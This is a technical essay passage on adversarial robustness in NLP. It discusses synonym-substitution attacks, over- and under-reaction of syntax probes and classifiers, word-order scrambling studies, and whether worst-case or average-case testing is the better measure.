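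| Texts | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, stricter rules | Meaning preserved (1–5), original rules | Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Sentences from film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
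| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The last two columns show average ratings of whether the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 means "agree". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported much better ratings of 0.91 and 0.86, on a scale where 1 means the two texts are similar. Morris and colleagues think the similarity question was too easy, since people may call two texts similar when they differ by only a few words.

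Strict thresholds also exclude sound replacements, so the attacks lost were not necessarily all faulty. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, but they judge the attacks more harshly. For an attack that uses WordNet, only 13% of single replacements scored above "somewhat agree" when judges saw them in context. An attack usually changes several words, and every change must be acceptable. If each has a 13% chance of being acceptable, two changes will both pass less than 2% of the time. From such calculations for four attack methods, they estimate that 96 to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

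Some attacks still succeed when the replacements are held to a higher standard. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people chose the replacements and succeeded 49% of the time when they had to keep the text natural and its sentiment unchanged. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to propose replacements. Human judges found the results more valid than TextFooler's, and with all constraints in place the attack succeeded in 31 to 76% of cases, depending on the test. The low success rates under strict rules therefore probably understate how often a sound replacement can fool a classifier.

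Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, sorted 26,600 word replacements from successful WordNet attacks on a news classifier. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun for a verb or a different tense. These figures do not apply directly to syntax, where a change of meaning is not a fault.

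Most of the wrong senses would probably not change the tree, though the 75.4% may include some cases like "oeuvre". The wrong forms are more likely to damage it. Automatic checks offer limited protection. Chiang and Lee found that the grammar checker used in such attacks misses most wrong verb forms. With 10 tries per sentence, even a faulty share of 3.8% would affect 32% of sentences.

### Does a near-zero average settle the matter?

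In La Malfa and colleagues' defence, Stanza's trees hardly changed under coPOS, with an average distance close to zero in all six collections. This is good evidence that a typical replacement is sound, but the worst-case drop depends on unusual replacements.

The "oeuvre" sentence had a tree distance of 2.0. If the average distance were 0.05, up to 2.5% of replacements could have a distance that large, even if Stanza made no mistakes. With one try per sentence, these replacements could add at most 0.025 to the average worst-case drop in UUAS or root accuracy. That limit rises to 0.22 with 10 tries and 0.92 with 100. La Malfa and colleagues do not state $k$, the number of tries per sentence. Faulty replacements could explain all of the drops in root accuracy of around 0.5 if $k$ was 100, but not if it was small.

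Two of the three, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, had themselves raised the problem of faulty replacements in *The King is Naked* (2022). They object that the usual tests don't stop a replacement from violating the task, since "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors. They also consider word replacement too narrow. A model that classifies "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" correctly may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

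Their alternative begins with a linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, and an ideal judge, or oracle, that rejects any generated text unsuited to the task. A model is robust to the rule if its average performance on the remaining texts is at most a small amount δ below its original performance $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[p']\ge p-\delta.$$

Here $p'$ is the performance on the generated texts $s'$. The definition uses an average, so a few faulty texts that the judge wrongly accepts have little effect on the result. The coPOS test drops the requirement to preserve meaning, which avoids many of the earlier objections, but it replaces the ideal judge with Stanza and the average with a maximum.

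La Malfa and Kwiatkowska built test sentences from templates such as "This … movie is not … …", with a list of words for each slot, so that they knew the correct label in advance. Networks with about 90% accuracy on ordinary film reviews scored only 40 to 48% on negated sentences. Training with interval bounds did not reliably help. It raised the score of convolutional networks on negation from 38% to between 47 and 50%, but lowered that of fully connected networks on reviews with mixed sentiment from 47% to below 30%. A guarantee against small changes to the word vectors is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other changes in wording.

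Templates would suit syntax too. If a researcher checks by hand which words fit "The … chased a …", every combination has the same known syntax tree, and there are few enough combinations to test them all. However, the sentences would be artificial and rather uniform.

For natural sentences, one could test every replacement of one or two words, rank the results by the size of the drop, and ask a trained annotator to check them from the top. The first replacement that leaves the tree intact gives the largest valid drop for that sentence. If most of the top-ranked replacements leave the tree intact, the annotator needs to make little more than one check per sentence, instead of thousands.

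## When does stability show that a model ignores syntax?

A stable output shows that a model ignores syntax only if the correct tree changed. La Malfa and colleagues used perturbations meant to leave the tree unchanged, so their test could not detect whether a model ignores syntax. A representation that did not depend on words or their order would pass any such test. For example, a probe that linked each word to the next would have a drop of zero under every word replacement and still recover about half the links in newspaper text.

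A high starting score makes this problem less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose a probe always links the noun after "with" to the noun before it. If most test sentences resemble "She ate pasta with cheese", the probe scores well, and it stays correct when "parmesan" replaces "cheese". Its output also stays the same when "gusto" replaces "cheese", but that output is wrong because "gusto" should be linked to "ate".

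### Over-reaction and under-reaction

There are two opposite failures:

| | Original sentence | Perturbed sentence | Correct tree | Predicted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over-reaction** | The dog chased a cat | The hound chased a cat | Stays the same | Changes |
| **Under-reaction** | She ate pasta with cheese | She ate pasta with gusto | Changes | Stays the same |

A model can wrongly change its answer when the meaning stays the same, or keep its answer when the meaning changes. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) calls these failures oversensitivity and overstability. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls them fickleness and obstinacy, and reports both in a version of BERT trained to recognise duplicate questions. BERT correctly matched a question about the difference between analog and digital systems with a reworded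 version. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question changed its answer to "not duplicates". When "difference" was replaced with "sameness" instead, its answer remained "duplicates", although the two questions now asked for opposite things.

The worst case is different for each failure. Write $t(s)$ for the correct tree of a sentence, $\hat t(s)$ for the predicted tree, and $d$ for the share of links that differ between two trees. Then

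$$\text{over-reaction}(s)=\max_{s':\;t(s')=t(s)} d\big(\hat t(s),\hat t(s')\big),$$

$$\text{under-reaction}(s)=\max_{s':\;\hat t(s')=\hat t(s)} d\big(t(s),t(s')\big).$$

The first formula measures the largest change in the prediction among perturbations that leave the correct tree unchanged. The second measures under-reaction, the largest change in the correct tree among perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. In the "gusto" example, one of the four correct links changes, so the under-reaction is at least 0.25.

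Both formulas need a budget, meaning a limit on how much the sentence can change. Without one, the worst under-reaction could come from an unrelated sentence for which the probe happens to predict the same tree. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of changes to images for this reason. Without that limit, any digit that a classifier mistook for an 8 would count as an altered 8.

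A drop in score can capture both failures if one scores the prediction for the original sentence against $t(s)$ and the prediction for the perturbed sentence against $t(s')$. The probe that links "gusto" to "pasta" then loses a quarter of its score. However, someone has to supply the correct tree whenever a perturbation changes it.

### Why preventing one failure can cause the other

Tramèr and colleagues show that a guarantee of stability within a fixed distance cannot prevent both failures. Their argument concerns image classifiers, but it also works for sentences if distance means the number of replaced words:

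1. Start with "She ate pasta with cheese". The nearest sentence with a different tree is one word away, with "gusto" in place of "cheese". Call this distance $\varepsilon^*$.
2. Some sentences with the same tree are further away. "He devoured noodles with parmesan" differs in four words.
3. If the guarantee covers only distances below $\varepsilon^*$, the model may over-react to the "parmesan" sentence.
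4. If the guarantee covers $\varepsilon^*$ or more, the model must give the "gusto" sentence the old tree, so it under-reacts.

The problem is that the distance does not match the correct answers. If it did, every input would be closer to inputs with the same answer than to any input with a different one. Finding such a distance is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input by copying the answer of its nearest labelled example.

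A model that always predicted the correct tree would have neither failure, and it would be right to break the guarantee in step 4. Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing perturbations with a linguistic rule instead of a distance, as long as the rule is reliable. Synonym replacement mostly keeps the tree, but a model trained to be stable when the noun "oeuvre" replaces the verb "work" would learn to under-react.

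Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They used a network proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered 100 images within that limit to make each look like a different digit. People saw a new digit in 37% of them, and the network agreed with people on 63%. When one of the researchers altered 50 images by hand, people saw a new digit in 88% of them, and agreement fell to 12% because the network missed nearly every change that people noticed. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label even for images that now showed another digit.

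An undefended network with ordinary training did better on this test than five networks designed for robustness. When people saw a new digit in an automatically altered image, the undefended network agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with 8 to 27% for the other five.

The result concerns a classifier's final answers and, as Tramèr and colleagues note, "implies nothing about the model's feature layers". They cite work that found the opposite pattern in those layers. Images of different classes can have nearly identical internal vectors in ordinary networks, but such pairs are hard to find for robust networks. A probe trained for stability could therefore start to under-react even if the vectors still encoded the change in syntax.

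### Does the trade-off hold for text?

It holds for some training methods but not all. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then attacked both models with synonyms and antonyms. In the synonym attack, they tried to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. In the antonym attack, they replaced one word with its opposite and counted the attack as successful if the model's answer stayed the same.

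| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

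SAFER, which trains on random synonym replacements, reduced over-reaction most but made under-reaction worse. A2T, another form of adversarial training, reduced over-reaction less and left under-reaction almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues' balanced method moves a sentence's vector closer to those of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. It reduced both failures with almost no change in accuracy.

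Some successful antonym attacks were not real failures, because the antonym did not change the correct answer. For example, replacing "great" with "bad" in a remark about the weather does not change the answer to a question about another part of the sentence. Such cases affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between training methods. The experiment also tests meaning instead of syntax, so it shows that the trade-off can occur in language models but not that it occurs in syntax probes.

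### Swapping words within and across phrases

Reordering words directly disturbs syntax while keeping the vocabulary the same. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) compared swaps that keep phrases intact with swaps that break them. They used Penn Treebank sentences and a tree that groups words into nested phrases, such as "a cat" inside "chased a cat".

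One experiment swapped either two whole phrases or two stretches of the same length that were not phrases. Another swapped two neighbouring words. Changing "The dog chased a cat" to "The dog chased cat a" keeps both swapped words inside their phrase, while changing it to "The chased dog a cat" moves words across a phrase boundary.

To measure the effect, they put the perturbed sentence's vectors back in the original word order and compared them with the original vectors. Their distortion score is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets, after rescaling every coordinate to have the same spread. It is 0 if nothing changed and about 1.41 if the new vectors are as different from the originals as randomly drawn ones would be.

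Swapping whole phrases changed BERT's vectors less than swapping other stretches of words, even for words that had not moved. Swapping neighbouring words distorted the vectors more when the words belonged to different phrases, and the distortion grew with the number of phrase boundaries between them. The effect became stronger in later layers. It remained after Alleman and colleagues controlled for how often the two words occur together, so separating familiar pairs does not fully explain it.

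Comparing the two kinds of swap is more informative than testing either one alone. A model that ignored word order would show no distortion from either, and a model that reacted equally to every swap would show the same distortion from both. The difference in distortion between the two kinds of swap is therefore evidence that BERT's vectors reflect phrase structure. But this difference is an average, so BERT may still fail to react to some broken phrases.

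To test whether distortion affects what a probe can predict, Alleman and colleagues also trained probes on normal sentences and applied them to the swapped ones. When distortion was greater, the probes tended to get worse at predicting distances in the phrase tree, but their loss in predicting parts of speech was little related to distortion.

### "At least one" and "on average"

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, were more pessimistic about models' use of word order. They tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They scrambled each pair of sentences in 100 ways, so that no word kept its original position. RoBERTa still gave the correct label to a pair that included the scrambled sentence "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

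For the large version of RoBERTa on MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, the results were:

| Requirement | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Correct label in the original order | 90.6% |
| Correct label for at least one of 100 scrambles | 98.7% |
| Correct label for more than a third of the scrambles | 79.4% |
| Correct label for all the scrambles | Just over 10% |

The "at least one" figure of 98.7% cannot distinguish a model that ignores word order from one that guesses, although it seems to show that word order hardly matters. A program that picked one of the three labels at random would get at least one right in 98.3% of examples after 10 tries, and in practically all of them after 100.

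The average is more useful. RoBERTa correctly labeled 70.7% of the scrambles of examples it had originally got right. For examples it had originally got wrong but solved in at least one scrambled order, the figure was 38.3%. These figures imply that it labeled about two thirds of all scrambles correctly. Guessing would get one third right, and an equally accurate model that ignored word order would get 90.6%. RoBERTa therefore relied heavily on the words, but their order still affected many of its answers.

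It is also unclear what a model should do with a scrambled sentence. Sinha and colleagues argue that such a sentence has no definite meaning, so no label is correct. But a model might partly reconstruct the original, as people can. Two experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and matched the original labels on 58% and 38% of them. Sinha and colleagues chose only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its 100% accuracy can't be fairly compared with the experts' scores.

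Two further experiments suggest that the stability comes largely from the task. RoBERTa reached 87.7% accuracy on normal sentences even when trained only on scrambled ones, so a model can mostly solve the task without word order. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled pairs, the "at least one" figure fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. A model that gave every scramble the same label would score about a third, so RoBERTa had probably learned to use word order to recognise scrambled text.

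### Swapping the subject and object

A smaller change gives a clearer test. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) swaps the subject and object of sentences such as "The chef chopped the onion", so the words stay the same but "onion" becomes the subject. A probe for grammatical role clearly distinguished the two uses of the same word across BERT's layers. UUAS could miss this change because it ignores link labels, and the nouns in second and fifth position still depend on the verb between them.

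Some models trained on shuffled text can nevertheless score well on dependency links. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) discusses such models, whose probe scores for dependency trees were only slightly below normal. It suggests that they recover links between neighbouring words but have more trouble the longer the link is. Scores on sentences with few long links would then miss much of the harm done by shuffling.

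Newer models are very sensitive to scrambling but, on one measure, hardly sensitive to role swaps. Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 models, including recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. They ranked sentence pairs by distance within each model, then measured how well these rankings agreed between models. The agreement was 0.47 for normal sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when it received scrambled sentences.

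Changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" barely affected the agreement. In a separate set of sentences, adding or removing a negation, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", cut the agreement from 0.43 to 0.18.

The result for role swaps is weak evidence of under-reaction because the measure uses only distances to other sentences, not the distance between a sentence and its own altered version. If a sentence about the president and the doctor and its role-swapped version are equally far from sentences about bicycles, the agreement hardly changes, even when their vectors are clearly different and a probe for grammatical role could tell them apart.

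### Testing both directions

A two-sided test includes changes that should affect the answer and changes that should not. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) ran such a test in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, using 50 programming problems and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They deleted parts of the problem description, replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, or reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min". They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem.

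After the deletions, 85% of programs still passed. Reversing a key word should normally make a program fail the old tests, but only 54% failed. With technical terms, where the right response was less clear, 56% passed.

These figures measure the two failures only roughly. Any program that failed the old tests counted as having adapted, even if it was broken, and some altered problems may still have been compatible with the old tests. It is also unclear how much text was deleted. Ismailov and Asanova report deleting 90% of the description, but they describe each step as deleting 10% of the remaining text, which would remove only 65% after ten steps.

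The models often seem to have recognised the problem from the function's name. When the name was neutral, the pass rate fell from about 85% to 65% on prompts with deletions and from 46% to 34% on prompts with reversals. The models therefore reacted more often to reversals, the important change, but also to deletions. The gap between the two reaction rates shrank from 39 points to 31, so if models should ignore deletions, greater sensitivity did not make them better at telling the two kinds of change apart.

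Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, measure this ability directly. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so they first test whether a change in the prompt has more effect than chance:

1. Sample several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one.
2. Measure how similar the original answers are to each other, and how similar they are to the new answers. The difference between these two sets of similarities is the size of the effect.
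3. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate the effect again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count a reaction if a random division rarely produces an effect as large as the real one, for example less than 5% of the time.

They then divide the changes into controls, which should not affect the answer, and targets, which should. The false-positive rate is the share of controls that cause a reaction, and the true-positive rate is the share of targets that do. A model that never reacts scores zero on both, and one that reacts to everything scores 100% on both. A good model has a low false-positive rate and a high true-positive rate.

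In the medical example, changing a patient's name was a control, and changing cholesterol enough to alter the recommended treatment was a target. The best model depended on the false-positive rate allowed. Phi-3 detected the most targets at 1%, and Mistral-7B detected the most at 5%. Like other measures of sensitivity, this one would give full credit for a switch from one wrong treatment to another.

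The same two rates would work for a syntax probe. Replacing "cheese" with "parmesan" would be a control, and replacing it with "gusto" would be a target. The predicted tree does not vary by chance, so one could count the predictions that change and then check whether each new tree is correct. La Malfa and colleagues found that synonyms and random words did nearly equal damage, which suggests that their probes might separate controls from targets poorly.

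Both rates are averages. Suppose each sentence has ten controls and ten targets, and a probe reacts to 10% of controls and misses 10% of targets. If these errors are all independent, the probe will make no errors in only about 12% of sentences.

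## Which arguments from adversarial robustness apply to language representations?

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs designed to make a model fail. Most of its arguments for worst-case or average-case testing concern image classifiers and security systems, and only some apply to syntax probes. The argument that a model must withstand attackers does not apply, because nobody gains by fooling a probe. A better reason for worst-case testing is that it can show whether a probe relies on superficial cues. The mathematics linking random errors to worst-case errors does not apply to word replacements, but it casts doubt on one explanation of why probes fail.

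### Attackers, guarantees and rare failures

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives three reasons for testing the worst case: to defend against attackers, to find failures that random testing would miss, and to compare machines with people.

An attacker chooses the input, so it hardly matters how rare a harmful input is in ordinary use. La Malfa and colleagues concede that their perturbations are not adversarial attacks in the strict sense. Probes are research tools, and no product acts on their output. Someone might attack a spam filter built on BERT, but they would want to change the filter's classification, not the syntax tree that a probe predicts from BERT's vectors. They would also have to preserve their message's meaning. The synonym method changes the meaning but keeps the syntax tree when it turns a "windpipe cell" into a "trachea cubicle".

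Another argument for measuring the worst case is that the average can't exceed it, however often people use each replacement. This is useful because nobody knows those frequencies. But the limit is only useful when the worst-case figure is low, and La Malfa and colleagues report high ones.

Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. If a powerful attacker fails to break the system, that is much better evidence that it is safe. But that evidence requires a search that finds failures more effectively than random testing, and La Malfa and colleagues pick their synonyms at random.

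An average error rate is enough to predict how many errors a parser will make at large scale. If it gets one sentence in 10,000 wrong and processes ten million sentences a day, it will get about 1,000 wrong each day. Scale alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a worst-case measure. The worst case matters more when a single failure does serious harm or when failures share a cause, such as a verb the parser handles badly. Losing one syntactic link rarely does serious harm, so for syntax, shared causes are the stronger reason to measure the worst case.

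Comparing models with people gives a weaker argument for syntax than for images. Carlini and colleagues note that small changes can reduce an image classifier to chance accuracy even where it normally outperforms people. La Malfa and colleagues contrast their probes with human syntax, which they call extremely robust to word substitution. But changing one word can also make people misread a sentence. "The horse ridden past the barn fell" is easy to read. If "raced" replaces "ridden", the syntax tree stays the same, but many readers take "raced" for the main verb and get stuck at "fell".

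A fair worst-case comparison between people and a probe would also search for the replacements that are worst for people, with as many tries as for the probe. Comparing averages is easier, because people and probes can be tested on the same random replacements. Stanza would be a biased benchmark, because the synonym method uses it to choose among candidate sentences.

### Has the probe learned syntax or a shortcut?

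Worst-case tests can also be useful when there is no attacker. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this with small images that each contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in the vertical class and darker by $a$ in the horizontal class.

A linear classifier can ignore the line and always be right by adding up the pixels. But in a 5×5 image with $a=0.01$, changing each pixel by 0.01 is enough to bring it to its decision boundary. A classifier that detects the line's direction is just as accurate on ordinary images, but fooling it requires a large change to the line itself. Measuring the smallest change that fools each classifier therefore shows a difference that measuring accuracy does not.

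A syntax probe might take a similar shortcut and find the root of a sentence by recognising common verbs. It would do well until a rare synonym replaced one of these verbs. The average-case drop would also reveal this failure if most synonyms caused it, but the worst-case drop is needed when only a few do.

This argument is hard to apply to the published results for two reasons. It compares classifiers of similar accuracy, but the probes of La Malfa and colleagues start from different scores. The shortcut may also belong to the probe rather than the representation.

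### Realistic changes and fair samples

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most defences against tiny changes to images do not address a realistic threat. One commonly cited threat is an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The paper recommends starting from what real attackers do. Spammers, for example, misspell the words that filters look for.

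In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until one fails. Errors can therefore occur without any perturbation. A probe with a UUAS of 0.7, for example, misses 30% of the links in unaltered sentences. Anyone who needs correct trees should look at the score after perturbation as well as the drop, because a probe that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 is still more useful than one that falls from 0.4 to 0.35.

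Carlini and colleagues defend simple, restricted tests by arguing that an image classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. This must be true if the realistic changes include all the restricted ones, because allowing more changes cannot improve the worst case. For text, the realistic changes often don't include all the restricted ones. People rarely write "trachea cubicle", so a probe that fails on it might still work on the variations people do write.

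Carlini and colleagues recommend that every claim of robustness specify the attacker's goal, abilities and knowledge, because otherwise no experiment can refute it. This recommendation from security applies even without an attacker. "The representation is robust" is too vague to test, but a testable claim about syntax might be: "With up to two WordNet synonyms per sentence, and the worst of 100 random tries, UUAS falls by less than 0.1 on average."

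The main practical advantage of the average is that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate it without bias, whereas no such sample gives the true worst case. But the estimate is unbiased only for the distribution sampled, and random WordNet synonyms may be far from how people write.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, gives his own view there that it is too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. He would weight the two cases by how often each occurs. In a comparison reproduced in the paper, one defended image classifier is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs.

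The same calculation works for drops. Let λ be the share of cases in which a sentence contains its worst replacement instead of a random one. The expected drop is

$$(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{avg}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{worst}}.$$

With ten tries per sentence, the invented representation E from earlier had an average-case drop of 0.10 and an average worst-case drop of 0.13, while F had drops of 0.05 and 0.20. F has the smaller expected drop as long as λ is below about 40%. The worst replacement seems unlikely to turn up that often without an attacker, so F is probably the better choice in that case.

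Gilmer and colleagues also recommend testing kinds of change that the model's designers did not prepare for. One classifier of handwritten digits had withstood every attack within its stated limits, but its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only unimportant background pixels. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error. For syntax, good results with synonyms may likewise not extend to other changes, such as a new tense or an added adverb. Averaging over several kinds of change would be more informative than searching one kind more thoroughly.

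### Worst directions and random directions

For image classifiers, there is a mathematical link between random and worst-case errors. Suppose a vector lies at distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. Let $w$ be the direction that leads straight to the boundary and $v$ any other direction, both of length 1. Moving a distance $t$ along $v$ covers only $t\,|v\cdot w|$ of the distance to the boundary, so reaching it takes

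$$t=\frac{r}{|v\cdot w|}.$$

(This allows movement either way along $v$.) The worst direction is $w$, which gives $t=r$. In $d$ dimensions, the squares of the coordinates of $v$ add up to 1. If $v$ is random, each square therefore averages $1/d$, and $|v\cdot w|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. The distance needed along a random direction is then about $\sqrt d$ times the distance needed along the worst one.

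BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and $\sqrt{768}$ is about 28, but the true factor varies widely between directions. In half of them, a vector must move more than 41 times as far as in the worst direction, while in one in 20 it must move less than 14 times as far.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the rule also holds approximately for boundaries that curve only slightly. They also consider an attacker limited to combinations of $m$ random directions, who must go about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far as an unrestricted attacker. When $d = 768$, this factor is about 28 for one direction and about 10 for eight. In tests on four image networks, with $m$ as low as 1% of $d$, the average distances were within 10% of this prediction.

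Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work from the error rate to the distance. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a vector. The noise in the direction of the boundary also has standard deviation σ, and an error occurs when it exceeds the distance $r$. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate is $\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma)$, so

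$$r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 means the boundary is 0.23 away. In 768 dimensions, the noise typically has a length of 2.8, about 12 times that distance. A classifier can therefore get 99% of noisy inputs right and still fail after a much smaller change in the worst direction. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the error rate would have to be about three in ten million.

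A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets at least 1% of the noisy versions of an image wrong, at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error. Ford and colleagues found that the distances to errors in real image networks were mostly close to the flat-boundary prediction. Training against worst-case changes also made the networks more accurate on noisy images. So for these images, average-case and worst-case robustness are closely connected, and improving one tends to improve the other.

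### Why words are different

These results assume that a vector can move any distance in any direction. But replacing "dog" with "hound" moves the vector a fixed distance in one step, and no sentence produces the vectors in between. Five synonyms give only five new points. A decision boundary could pass very close to "dog" without separating it from any of them, or lie much further away and separate it from all five. The nearest error may therefore be a vector that no sentence produces.

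The jumps are also unlikely to point in random directions, because related words differ in systematic ways, such as how common or formal they are. And a probe that predicts a whole tree has many boundaries, one for each way the tree can change.

As a result, an average error rate no longer determines how close the worst case is. With 100 sentences and 100 possible replacements for each, an average error rate of 1% means that 100 replacements cause errors. If these are spread evenly, every sentence has one harmful replacement, so 100% of the sentences fail in the worst case. If they all occur in one sentence, only 1% of the sentences fail.

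Limiting an attacker to a list of words also weakens the attack. Even if 100 synonyms moved a 768-dimensional vector in random directions, the best of them would have to move it about 11 times as far as the worst possible direction would to reach a flat boundary. If the attacker could combine the 100 directions freely, the distance would be only 2.8 times as far. Results for attacks that adjust every pixel of an image, or every coordinate of a word vector, are therefore weak evidence about attacks that replace words.

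Good results with random changes are weak evidence about the worst change, and this general lesson does apply to language representations. The geometry also raises a problem for one of La Malfa and colleagues' explanations of brittleness. They suggest that vectors are hard to tell apart in high-dimensional spaces, where a probe can fit a boundary that works on its training sentences but fails on slight variations. But for a boundary at a given distance, extra dimensions make a random movement of a given length less likely to cross it. If swapping in a synonym moved the vector in a random direction, high dimensionality would make the probe more robust to the swap.

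Large drops from randomly chosen synonyms therefore suggest that synonyms move the vectors a long way or move them in directions to which the probe is especially sensitive. To separate these explanations, one could measure how far each synonym moves the vectors, move the original vectors the same distance in a random direction, and run the probe again. If the random movement did as much damage, distance would be enough to explain the drop, but if it did much less, the direction would matter. This experiment tests only the probe and its vectors, so the moved vectors need not correspond to a real sentence.

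### Does robustness cost accuracy?

La Malfa and colleagues infer from the large drops on EWT that robustness may conflict with performance. They say this trade-off "certainly" accounts for the fragility of overfitted probes.

Such a trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case in which the most accurate classifier combines many weak clues. For example, suppose the correct label is +1 or −1, and each of 900 measurements equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single measurement is barely better than guessing, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.2 against the label, a small change compared with the noise, reduces this to 0.1%. If another clue is right 90% of the time and the attacker can't alter it, a robust classifier has to rely on that clue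 and accept 90% accuracy.

This shows that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists for some kinds of data, not for all. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, but also cites work that reduced it by training on more unlabelled data, so part of it may come from having too few examples. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites an objection by Stutz and colleagues, who distinguish altered inputs that still look like real data from those that do not. Robustness to realistic variations need not conflict with accuracy, since a model has to handle such variations anyway.

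The cost also differs greatly between datasets. Robey and colleagues compared ordinary training with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses the worst change that an attack can find for each image:

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 84.4% | 1.3% | 47.1% |
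| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.4% | 91.2% | 2.7% | 44.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Training for robustness lowered accuracy by ten points on the photographs but by only 0.2 points on the digits. On house numbers, a different method of adversarial training reached 52.0% accuracy under attack and lost only 0.6 points on unaltered images. The loss also varied in language models. Certified training clearly lowered accuracy on film reviews, while balanced training on synonyms and antonyms hardly affected accuracy.

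The trade-off between accuracy and robustness does not explain the results for syntax probes, because it concerns models trained to be robust, and La Malfa and colleagues did not train their probes that way. Overfitting is a different problem. An overfitted probe does worse on new sentences and may also be more fragile, so reducing overfitting could improve both accuracy and robustness.

A real trade-off between accuracy and robustness is still possible in syntax. A parser that used only parts of speech would give the same tree whenever one noun replaced another. But it could not tell "ate pasta with cheese" from "ate pasta with gusto", so it would lose accuracy wherever the tree depends on the words themselves. A parser that uses the words can be more accurate, but an unfamiliar synonym may mislead it. In principle, a parser could get both the original and the altered sentence right, as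 long as the altered sentence has a clear correct tree.

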